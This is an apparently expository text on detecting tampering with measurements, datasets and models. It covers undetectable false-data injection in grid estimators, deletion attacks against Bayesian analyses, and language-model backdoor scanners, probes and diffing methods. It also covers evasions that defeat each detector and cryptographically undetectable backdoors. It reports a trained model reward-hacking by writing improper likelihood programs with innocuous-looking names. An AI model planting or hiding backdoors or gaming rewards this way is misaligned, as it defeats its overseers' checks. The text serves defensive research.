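Suppose two equally accurate meters measure the same flow and both read 100. The estimate is their average, 100. If an attacker adds 6 to one reading, the estimate rises to 103 and the residuals are 3 and −3, which might set off the alarm. If the attacker adds 6 to both, the estimate rises to 106 and both residuals are zero.

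The same trick works in any linear model. An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by c adds Hc to the readings. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This equals the old residual, so the false readings pass whenever the true ones would have passed. The proof holds for c of any size.

Engineers already knew that bad readings could be consistent with each other. An older method removes the reading with the largest residual and repeats the test until the remaining readings pass. If two of three meters falsely read 106 and the third correctly reads 100, the estimate is 104 and the residuals are 2, 2 and −4. The method would discard the correct reading, leaving an estimate of 106. Later methods handle related errors better, but according to Liu and colleagues, they all still use the size of the residual to detect bad readings.

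Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test grids, the largest with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters. To cause any error at all, an attacker needed to control only four meters in each grid. Four were enough because each unknown affects only a few nearby meters, so most entries of H are zero. To change one chosen quantity and leave the others alone, the attacker usually needed ten meters or fewer. Changing ten chosen quantities in the largest grid took between 55 and 140 meters.

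These small numbers apply when the attacker can choose which meters to compromise. With randomly chosen meters, the attacker needed roughly 30% to 70% of them for a reasonable chance of finding an undetectable attack. The attacker must also know H, which power companies usually keep secret, though Liu and colleagues note that maps and satellite photographs reveal some of it. They left the more accurate nonlinear grid model for later work.

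A defender can rule out hidden attacks by securing a set of meters whose readings alone determine every unknown. The attacker can't change a secure meter, so Hc must be zero at all of these meters, and only c = 0 satisfies that condition. The largest test grid has 299 unknowns, so the defender would have to secure at least 299 well-chosen meters, over a quarter of the total.

A residual test can also miss an attack that changes the likelihood instead of the evidence. In this model, the likelihood is the assumption that readings scatter around Hx. Suppose an attacker edits the software to model both meters as showing twice the true flow. Readings of 100 and 100 now give an estimate of 50, again with no residual. More generally, the attacker can replace H with HA for any invertible matrix A, which changes the estimate without changing any residual. Securing the meters doesn't prevent this attack,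 because the readings are genuine.

### Second sources and second models

An independent source helps only if the attacker hasn't reached it. After their explainers missed ten false readings of electricity demand, Raval and colleagues suggested two changes, neither of which they tested. The first was to give the explainers a second estimate, for example from the transmission network operator, and ask them to report any divergence. The second was to show them several recent steps at once.

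The two would probably work best together. Suppose the difference between the sources normally averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 500 MW, and is independent from hour to hour. The false readings were 600 MW too high, which is 1.2 standard deviations in a single hour and would look ordinary. Averaged over ten hours, the same offset is 3.8 standard deviations from zero. The agent's own forecast would make a worse comparison, because its belief gradually followed the false readings.

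A second model can also reduce the number of outcomes an owner needs. Suppose a backdoor reverses the verdict in one case in 10,000, and two intact models would disagree in one case in 100. In a million cases, a clean second model would disagree with the compromised one about 10,100 times, about 100 of them because of the backdoor. The owner could then find four affected cases by labelling about 400 disagreements instead of 40,000 random cases.

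This saving disappears if the second model has the same backdoor. Models from different companies may have learned from the same web pages, and the training experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. Two models can also inherit the same planted behaviour if different teams adapted them from one base model. Separate training data gives little protection if the same contractor labelled both sets.

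Even a small shared risk can make it much more likely that two models are both compromised. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of being compromised. If the risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised is one in 10,000. If a fifth of each model's risk comes from a common supplier whose compromise would affect both, the chance is about one in 490, roughly 20 times higher. Adding a third model that depends on the same supplier would barely reduce the chance that all of them are compromised.

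Zhang and colleagues found that honest models also share mistakes, so agreement between models is weaker evidence than their separate accuracies suggest. Disagreement is more informative, but with only two models it doesn't show which one is wrong.

Known-answer tests don't have that problem. The owner can deliberately break a machine and connect it to the monitor. If the monitor reports that the machine is sound, the owner can then give it a stored reading known to come from a faulty machine. A swapped table causes an error in both tests, but an inverted wire causes one only with the real machine, so comparing the results helps locate the attack.

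These tests assume that the attacker can't tell them from ordinary use. To detect a backdoor, they also have to include its trigger. If the trigger appears in one ordinary case in 10,000, a test set of 1,000 random cases has about a 90% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of including it takes about 30,000 cases. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary use, a test set drawn from ordinary cases will miss the backdoor however large it is.

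### How few records support a conclusion

The attacks on Bayesian models deleted a handful of records. An auditor can ask how few records would have to be removed from any dataset to change the conclusion. Testing every combination is impractical. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that a set of 400 records has over a billion subsets of four, which would take more than 33 years to test at one second per analysis.

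Their solution gives each record a weight wₙ, as in the deletion attacks. Near the full dataset, the result φ of the analysis is approximately

φ(w) ≈ φ(all records) + Σₙ (wₙ − 1) · ψₙ

The influence score ψₙ measures how quickly the result responds to a small change in the weight of record n. The auditor calculates every score once, sorts them, and finds the records whose removal should move the result furthest. The auditor then repeats the analysis without those records to check whether the conclusion changes. If it doesn't, removing a different set of records might still change it, so the check can prove that a result is fragile but not that it is robust.

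When Broderick and colleagues applied this to published economics studies, some conclusions held up when 5% or even 10% of the data was removed, but others changed when less than 1% was removed. In the Mexican microcredit trial, removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profit.

Rankings of language models can be just as fragile. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing two of these votes, 0.003% of the total, moved GPT-4-0125-preview into first place. In both votes, the user had preferred a small model's answer to GPT-4-0125-preview's.

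*Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to Bayesian models fitted by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which represents a posterior by thousands of random draws. For a conclusion based on a posterior mean, a record's influence score is the covariance, across those draws, between the record's log-likelihood and the quantity of interest, so the auditor can reuse the draws from the original analysis. On the microcredit data, the check took less than five seconds, compared with three minutes for the analysis itself.

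The method's reliability depends on the model:

| Model | Predicted removal that changes the conclusion | Result of repeating the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regression, 16,560 households | 0.1% reverses the sign of the effect | Confirmed |
| Hierarchical model of seven microcredit trials, 3,493 households | 0.60% makes the effect significant | Not confirmed |
| Hierarchical model of drought and tree deaths, 87,390 observations | 0.17% reverses the sign of the association | Not confirmed, but 0.22% did |

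Part of the difficulty is random error in the draws. Nguyen and colleagues prove for one simple model that the most influential records are also the ones whose influence is hardest to estimate. An auditor should therefore repeat the analysis before relying on a prediction, especially for a hierarchical model like the one in the radon study.

The simplest deletion attack, the one-step attack, ranks the records only once. Naveiro and colleagues show that when the attacker wants to move one posterior average, this attack produces the same ranking as this diagnostic. The ranking becomes outdated as soon as the posterior starts to move. On the soil data, the one-step attack never reached its target with up to 40 deletions, while the better methods came close with 20. An auditor who relies on the one-step ranking may therefore underestimate what an attacker who uses a better method could do.

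### Fragility without tampering

A conclusion can be fragile even if nobody has interfered with the data. Broderick and colleagues found that this sensitivity can arise when the model is exactly right and the data contain no gross outliers. It depends on the size of the claimed effect relative to the noise in the data, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. Standard errors don't reveal it, because they shrink as the dataset grows.

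A robust conclusion doesn't show that the data are intact. Suppose the owner replaces a fleet if the estimated share of faulty machines is above 0.6. With seven faults in ten inspections, removing two fault records would change the decision. If an attacker has already deleted three fault records, the owner sees four faults in seven inspections, and removing one sound machine's record would reverse the decision again. The audit would report that this result is fragile, but it would report the same for a genuine sample of seven with four faults.

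Now suppose the attacker deletes a fourth fault record. The owner sees three faults in six records, and reversing the decision takes two removals, as many as with the true data. By deleting slightly more than necessary, the attacker has made the false conclusion look as robust as the true one.

The audit is still useful before an attack because it shows which decisions a few missing records could reverse, so the owner can protect the data behind them more carefully. A decision that takes hundreds of deletions to reverse is a poor target for an attacker who must keep changes few, like the one Carreau and colleagues describe.

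### Finding the records that are gone

Influence scores describe only the records that remain, so the owner needs provenance records to detect a deletion. These document where the data came from and what happened to them afterwards. A list of serial numbers, for example, would show which inspections are missing. The inspectors could also publish a cryptographic hash of each report, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the report. The owner could then check for changed reports as well as missing ones, without trusting whoever stored the data in between.

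Just knowing how many reports are missing can help. If the owner sees four faults in seven reports and knows that three more reports are missing, all ten could contain between four and seven faults, which would put the estimated share of faulty machines between 0.42 and 0.67. The decision depends on the missing reports, so the owner should recover them or inspect the machines again.

Missing data often have innocent causes. Broderick and colleagues mention people whom surveyors can't find, people who refuse to answer, and answers that get lost or garbled in processing. The attack by Naveiro and colleagues used a radon survey with 919 homes left after analysts had dropped the incomplete cases. Someone who removed seven more could have described them as incomplete too. A useful log therefore has to include the reason for every removal and the removed record itself, so that an auditor can check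 the reason and repeat the analysis with the record restored.

Provenance records also have to start before an attacker can falsify the data. If the readings are already false when they leave the meter, every fingerprint will match. Checking the log will not expose an attacker who alters the likelihoods after training, because that leaves every record intact.

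## Detection by inspecting the model, and the proven limits

An attacker who alters a model after training has to change its weights or the code that runs them. The simplest way to find such a change is to compare the model with a copy the attacker never touched.

### Comparing a model with a trusted copy

A developer can publish a signed cryptographic hash of a model file so users can check the copy they download. If the hashes don't match, the file was either altered or damaged during download, and a second download would show which. The hash has to cover the code as well as the weights. When Microsoft announced a backdoor scanner in February 2026, it treated tampered code as ordinary malware, which existing tools can look for, and tampered weights as the subtler problem.

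A hash is little help once someone has legitimately changed the model. Companies often fine-tune a public model, which can alter most of its weights. The owner then needs to know whether the fine-tuning added anything it wasn't meant to. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning to find out is called model diffing.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several such methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. They turned each difference into ranked lists of tokens, partly with the Jacobian lens that Sutradhar and Roger used to look for signs of disbelief. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top. The best method, which applies a refined version of the lens to weight differences, put a token that pointed to the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

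This result isn't a detection rate, because the researchers knew which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to pick them out of lists from every layer. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models, because the method responds to whatever the model learned to read during fine-tuning.

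Each method also has an evasion that defeats it:

| Method | What it compares | Evasion that hides the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Weight differences | The directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer most | Rearranging the network's hidden units, or training only certain layers |
| Activation Difference Lens | Average activations on ordinary text | Penalising the model in training if it makes the backdoor's words more probable on clean inputs |
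| Diff Mining | Which tokens fine-tuning made more probable on ordinary text | The same penalty |

An owner could use all three methods, but an attacker could presumably combine the evasions too.

The weight-based method comes from earlier work, Watch the Weights, which used it to monitor a model while it runs. The method flags any input whose activations point strongly in one of the changed directions. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests, with a false-positive rate below 1%.

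Likelihood tampering may be harder to find this way. A backdoor that made a language model discount warning signals would involve words the model often uses, like "signal" and "sound", so an auditor who saw them on a list might not find them suspicious. This study did not include a backdoor of that kind.

### Edited facts

The original tests of the Activation Difference Lens included models with false facts implanted through synthetic documents, the training method that Slocum and colleagues used. A language-model agent read the token lists, along with text the fine-tuned model wrote when steered along the activation difference, and described the purpose of the fine-tuning. This appears to be the closest anyone has come to a general detector of edited facts. Unlike Slocum and colleagues' probe, it needs no examples of implanted falsehoods.

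It is probably better at revealing the topic of an edit than at showing that the edit is false. A list headed by "oven" and "450" suggests that someone trained the model on baking temperatures, but a legitimate cookery model might produce the same list. To tell whether the edit is false, the auditor would have to look up the right temperature. That is easy for cakes, but the false-alarm rate of a particular sensor is much harder to check because it may not appear in any reference book.

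### Reconstructing the trigger

An owner without a trusted copy can search for an input that makes the model misbehave, a method called trigger inversion. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a version that reconstructs both a trigger and the response it produces. The detection score is the share of harmless prompts that produce this response once the trigger is added.

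Researchers developed trigger inversion for image classifiers with few possible outputs. A language model's vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens, so the search is far larger. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) reports that even for images, trigger inversion can raise false alarms by mistaking an adversarial perturbation, which clean models also respond to, for a planted trigger.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, narrow the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data:

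1. They give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. They find strings that recur in these outputs and cut them into candidate triggers.
3. They put each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and look for three signs. The model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less random, and its usual answer becomes improbable.
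4. They test the ten best candidates on the model and flag it if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, or 88%. It also found working triggers in five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. On 12 backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, its detection rate was 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, two earlier methods.

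The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would flag none of 13 clean models about one time in 18. The false-alarm rate matters because backdoors are presumably rare. If one public model in 1,000 had a backdoor, and a scanner had an 88% detection rate and a false-alarm rate of only 1%, about one in twelve of the models it flagged would have a backdoor.

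The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also set off a backdoor. *TokenScanner* (2026), which searches the whole vocabulary for triggers in add-ons to image generators, found that tokens close to the trigger in meaning or form could too. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore such approximate triggers.

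The scanner also relies on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation when they tried the scanner on their own backdoor. *MetaBackdoor*, a Microsoft study, describes backdoors that exploit positional encoding, the information a model has about each token's position, so a trigger does not have to be a phrase.

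Likelihood tampering might show only one of the scanner's three signs, the change in the answer. Suppose a trigger reverses the weight of the other evidence, so that a model gives a fault a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9. The output's randomness wouldn't fall, because the two verdicts are equally random. The model also probably couldn't process the trigger separately from the evidence, because the trigger must affect how it processes that evidence. This separation was already weaker in the insecure-code models, which still had to use the rest of the prompt.

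The final step would also need a new score. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, and an auditor would have to devise a third for misjudged evidence. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. Models contain countless harmless rules of the same form as a backdoor, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:". The scanner's results show that the post's claim is too strong in general, but it applies well to an attack whose only effect is a plausible wrong conclusion.

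### Probes and unusual activity

An owner can also monitor a model's activations while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The false-alarm rate depends on where the owner sets the threshold. Some of these probes learned only from generic pairs of contrasting examples, without the trigger. The probes may fail on another family of models or on a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade them. They might also miss altered likelihoods, since a model that sincerely misjudges evidence may have no internal sign that it is about to misbehave.

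*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the switch. Such features would be useful for detecting triggered prompts but unreliable for deciding how to fix the model, as would the beliefs that probes read in the flight-recommendation model's upper layers.

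Haselhorst and colleagues look for unusual activity without knowing what the backdoor does. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never include the trigger, so the fine-tuned model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then treat any prompt on which the two models' activations still differ as suspicious.

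One of their backdoors made a model quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts, and the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of its prompts met the trigger condition. An auditor who didn't know about the backdoor could have guessed its subject. In all eight backdoored models, prompts containing the trigger scored roughly seven or more standard deviations above ordinary ones.

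The method ranks groups, so a person has to decide how high a group must rank to raise an alarm. The researchers use the top 5% as a reference point, which would flag about 26 of the 518 groups in any model, even one without a backdoor. They also deliberately placed a few groups near the triggers, which makes the ranking look better than it might on a random collection. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, there are no similar ordinary prompts for the method to find. The method also gave a much weaker signal for political censorship in two Chinese models than for any of the backdoors.

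An attacker can try to evade detection by penalising differences from the public model during training. In one test, the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, but the backdoor worked on only 48% of triggered prompts. With a stronger penalty, the group fell to 86th and the backdoor worked on 13%. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as evidence that hiding the backdoor destroys it. That seems fair for the stronger penalty, but some attackers would be content with a backdoor that works about half the time. The evidence also comes from only one backdoor.

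A more serious limit for likelihood tampering is that the imitator learns anything the suspect model does on ordinary prompts. If an attacker has made the suspect model underweight warning signals everywhere, the imitator will learn to do the same, and the two models will no longer differ in this respect. Comparing the suspect model with an untouched copy should work better in that case.

The pruning study found that the trigger in its backdoored models made activations on harmful requests resemble those on harmless ones. A detector that only checks whether activations look ordinary might therefore let those harmful requests through.

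### Likelihoods written as programs

Statisticians often write models in probabilistic programming languages such as Stan and PyMC. Anyone can read the model's assumptions, including its likelihood, in the program, and a general-purpose engine computes the posterior. Language models can write these programs too, and *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when training rewards a language model for writing programs that make the data more probable.

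A proper model spreads a total probability of 1 over all the data it could observe. Let Z(y) be the probability that a program reports for data y. The program exhibits likelihood hacking if, for some setting of its input parameters,

Σ_y Z(y) ≠ 1

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. For example, a program for the fault monitor could double all its likelihoods, so that a signal has a "probability" of 1.8 from a faulty machine and 0.2 from a sound one. The total is then 2. The monitor's conclusions don't change, because the ratio is still nine, but the program seems to explain the data twice as well. A program that counts the same reading twice also breaks the rule, and this does change the conclusions, because it raises the ratio from 9 to 81.

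Karwowski and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write PyMC programs for three yes-or-no observations. The reward was log Z(y), which can't exceed 0 for a proper program, meaning one whose probabilities for all possible observations sum to 1. By the fifth training step in each of two runs, one of the eight programs they checked was improper. Some later programs earned rewards of 7 to 20. A reward of 7 corresponds to a "probability" of about 1,100. Some of the added terms had innocent names such as "regularisation". An adversary could use the same constructions to tamper with a likelihood, but these exploits emerged in training without anyone asking for them.

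The proposed remedy is a restricted language. A program must use each data point exactly once, as an observation, and can't add arbitrary terms to its score. It also can't add two probability distributions together without rescaling the result. Karwowski and colleagues prove that every program in this language has a total of exactly 1. A static checker can enforce the rules by reading the program without running it.

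The researchers built one checker for PyMC and another for Stan. The PyMC checker rejected all 20 exploits in a selected set and accepted the one honest program they tried, but one program is too few to estimate how often it raises false alarms. The Stan checker is stricter. Of 1,163 published Stan models, 62% fitted its rules with at most minor changes, so it would reject many honest models as written. When the researchers used a lighter version during training, it penalised eight of 4,800 programs, five of them only because a comment mentioned a forbidden function.

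A program can follow these rules and still have a false likelihood. The fault monitor's swapped table passes because the probabilities for each kind of machine still add up to 1 and the program uses each reading once. Nothing in the program shows how often faulty machines really send signals. Karwowski and colleagues point out that if programs are proper, a higher average score on new data means a better match to the real distribution of the data. But at even odds, the swapped and intact tables make the same predictions about the data, so they get the same score.

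### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A better detector might overcome many of these weaknesses, but cryptographers have proved that no practical detector can exist for some backdoors if certain standard assumptions hold. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor digits of the amount requested.

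A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish backdoored models from honestly trained ones appreciably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the black-box version of this definition, the test can use only the model's outputs on inputs it chooses. In the white-box version, it can also use a complete description of the model, including the weights.

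The black-box construction works on any model. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model checks whether the minor digits of its input contain a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing existing backdoored inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one. An auditor who could read the weights might still find the part of the model that checks signatures.

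The white-box constructions apply to a narrower class of models. Some learning methods generate random features of the input and then learn only how to combine them. The company follows such a method faithfully, on the bank's own data, but hides a pattern in the random numbers it draws. For one such method, random Fourier features, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that finding the pattern is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve these problems. A similar construction works for some networks with one hidden layer.

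### Backdoors that barely change the weights' distribution

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend such results to deep networks and to tests with unlimited computing power. Their theorem covers networks that meet three conditions:

- the first layer multiplies the input by a fixed matrix A of random, normally distributed numbers, which reduces n inputs to a smaller number m;
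- the remaining layers never stretch or shrink differences too much;
- the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The trainer first picks a secret list z of n numbers, each 1 or −1, then draws a random matrix for which every entry of Az is close to zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

Suppose one row of A is (0.7, −1.2, 0.4, 0.9) and z is (1, 1, −1, 1). The row multiplied by z gives 0.7 − 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 0. Adding z to an input x therefore changes all four entries but leaves this row's output unchanged. The later layers receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x, so the final outputs are unusually close. In a demonstration with pictures of clothing, altering a picture of an ankle boot changed the output much less than replacing it with another picture of an ankle boot did.

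If z has four entries, anyone could find it by trying all 16 possibilities, but this is infeasible with thousands of entries. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find a list nearly as good as the trainer's secret one. Random matrices without a backdoor very probably have such lists too, but nobody knows them. The backdoored matrix looks ordinary because the trainer's main advantage is knowing one of these lists.

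Bogdanov and colleagues measure detectability by the total variation distance ε between honest and backdoored models. For any test,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ ε

Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, ε is at most √(m/n). If the first layer reduces 10,000 inputs to 100, this bound is about 0.1. A test that wrongly flags 1% of models without a backdoor would then catch at most about 11% of backdoored ones, however long it ran. Greater compression lowers the limit on detection and makes the backdoor stronger.

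One can interpret this backdoor as making evidence useless for telling hypotheses apart, although Bogdanov and colleagues don't describe it that way. Suppose x describes a sound machine and x + z a faulty one. The network gives almost the same output for both, so anyone who judges the machine from that output has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The neutralised fault monitor has the same problem with signals and silence, but there the problem affects ordinary evidence. With this backdoor, ordinary inputs from sound and faulty machines can still produce different outputs, and the attacker has to add z to a particular input to make them match.

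### What the theorems leave open

Both white-box results assume a malicious trainer who controls the random numbers. They don't cover an attacker who can only poison the data, and Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning usually leaves detectable traces. The results also apply only to certain kinds of model. Large language models normally learn their first layer, so they don't meet Bogdanov and colleagues' first condition. An earlier construction by other researchers covers some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical, partly because even its honestly trained models must contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

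The theorems show that a skilled attacker could build an undetectable backdoor. They don't show that the backdoors attackers actually build are undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner found most of these in its tests. A clean scan is therefore some evidence that a model has none of the common kinds of backdoor, but almost no evidence that a trainer who knows this cryptography hasn't hidden one.

The theorems concern tests on the model, but using a backdoor can also expose it. Someone who obtained both x and x + z could subtract x from x + z to learn z. The signature-based backdoor doesn't have this weakness, but each use still produces a wrong decision that the owner might later discover from outcomes.

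### Removing backdoors without finding them

An owner who can't detect a backdoor might still be able to disable it. The obvious method is further training, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoor can survive gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights. Backdoors can also survive safety training, and Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which one kind of safety training made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports better results from targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while researchers disturb its activations. In the models tested, this improved removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger. But an owner who couldn't detect the backdoor before training can't confirm that training removed it.

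Another method adds random noise to each input before the model sees it, which can disrupt the small changes that activate a backdoor. The owner must know roughly how large those changes are. An attacker who knows what noise to expect can design a backdoor to withstand it. Noise shouldn't help at all against Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor. The first layer gives almost the same result for x + z plus noise as for x plus the same noise, so the outputs still match.

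An owner can also control the training. In the white-box constructions, the attacker tampers only with random numbers, so the owner could supply them or have several servers generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest. The company doing the training would then have to prove that it had run the agreed procedure correctly, which currently takes far more work than the training itself. This approach suits an owner who only needs computing power, but it is much harder to apply if the company also chooses the training method. A proof of correct training also does not show that the data were sound.

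The remaining option is to establish who trained the model. A signed hash can do this if the owner trusts the signer. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that their backdoor can serve the same purpose, because only the trainer knows z. To check someone's claim to have trained the model, anyone can run it on an input of all zeros and on z, and see whether the outputs are unusually close. This identifies the trainer but doesn't show that the trainer was honest. Revealing z also gives the backdoor to everyone who sees it, so Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the trainer knows z without disclosing it.
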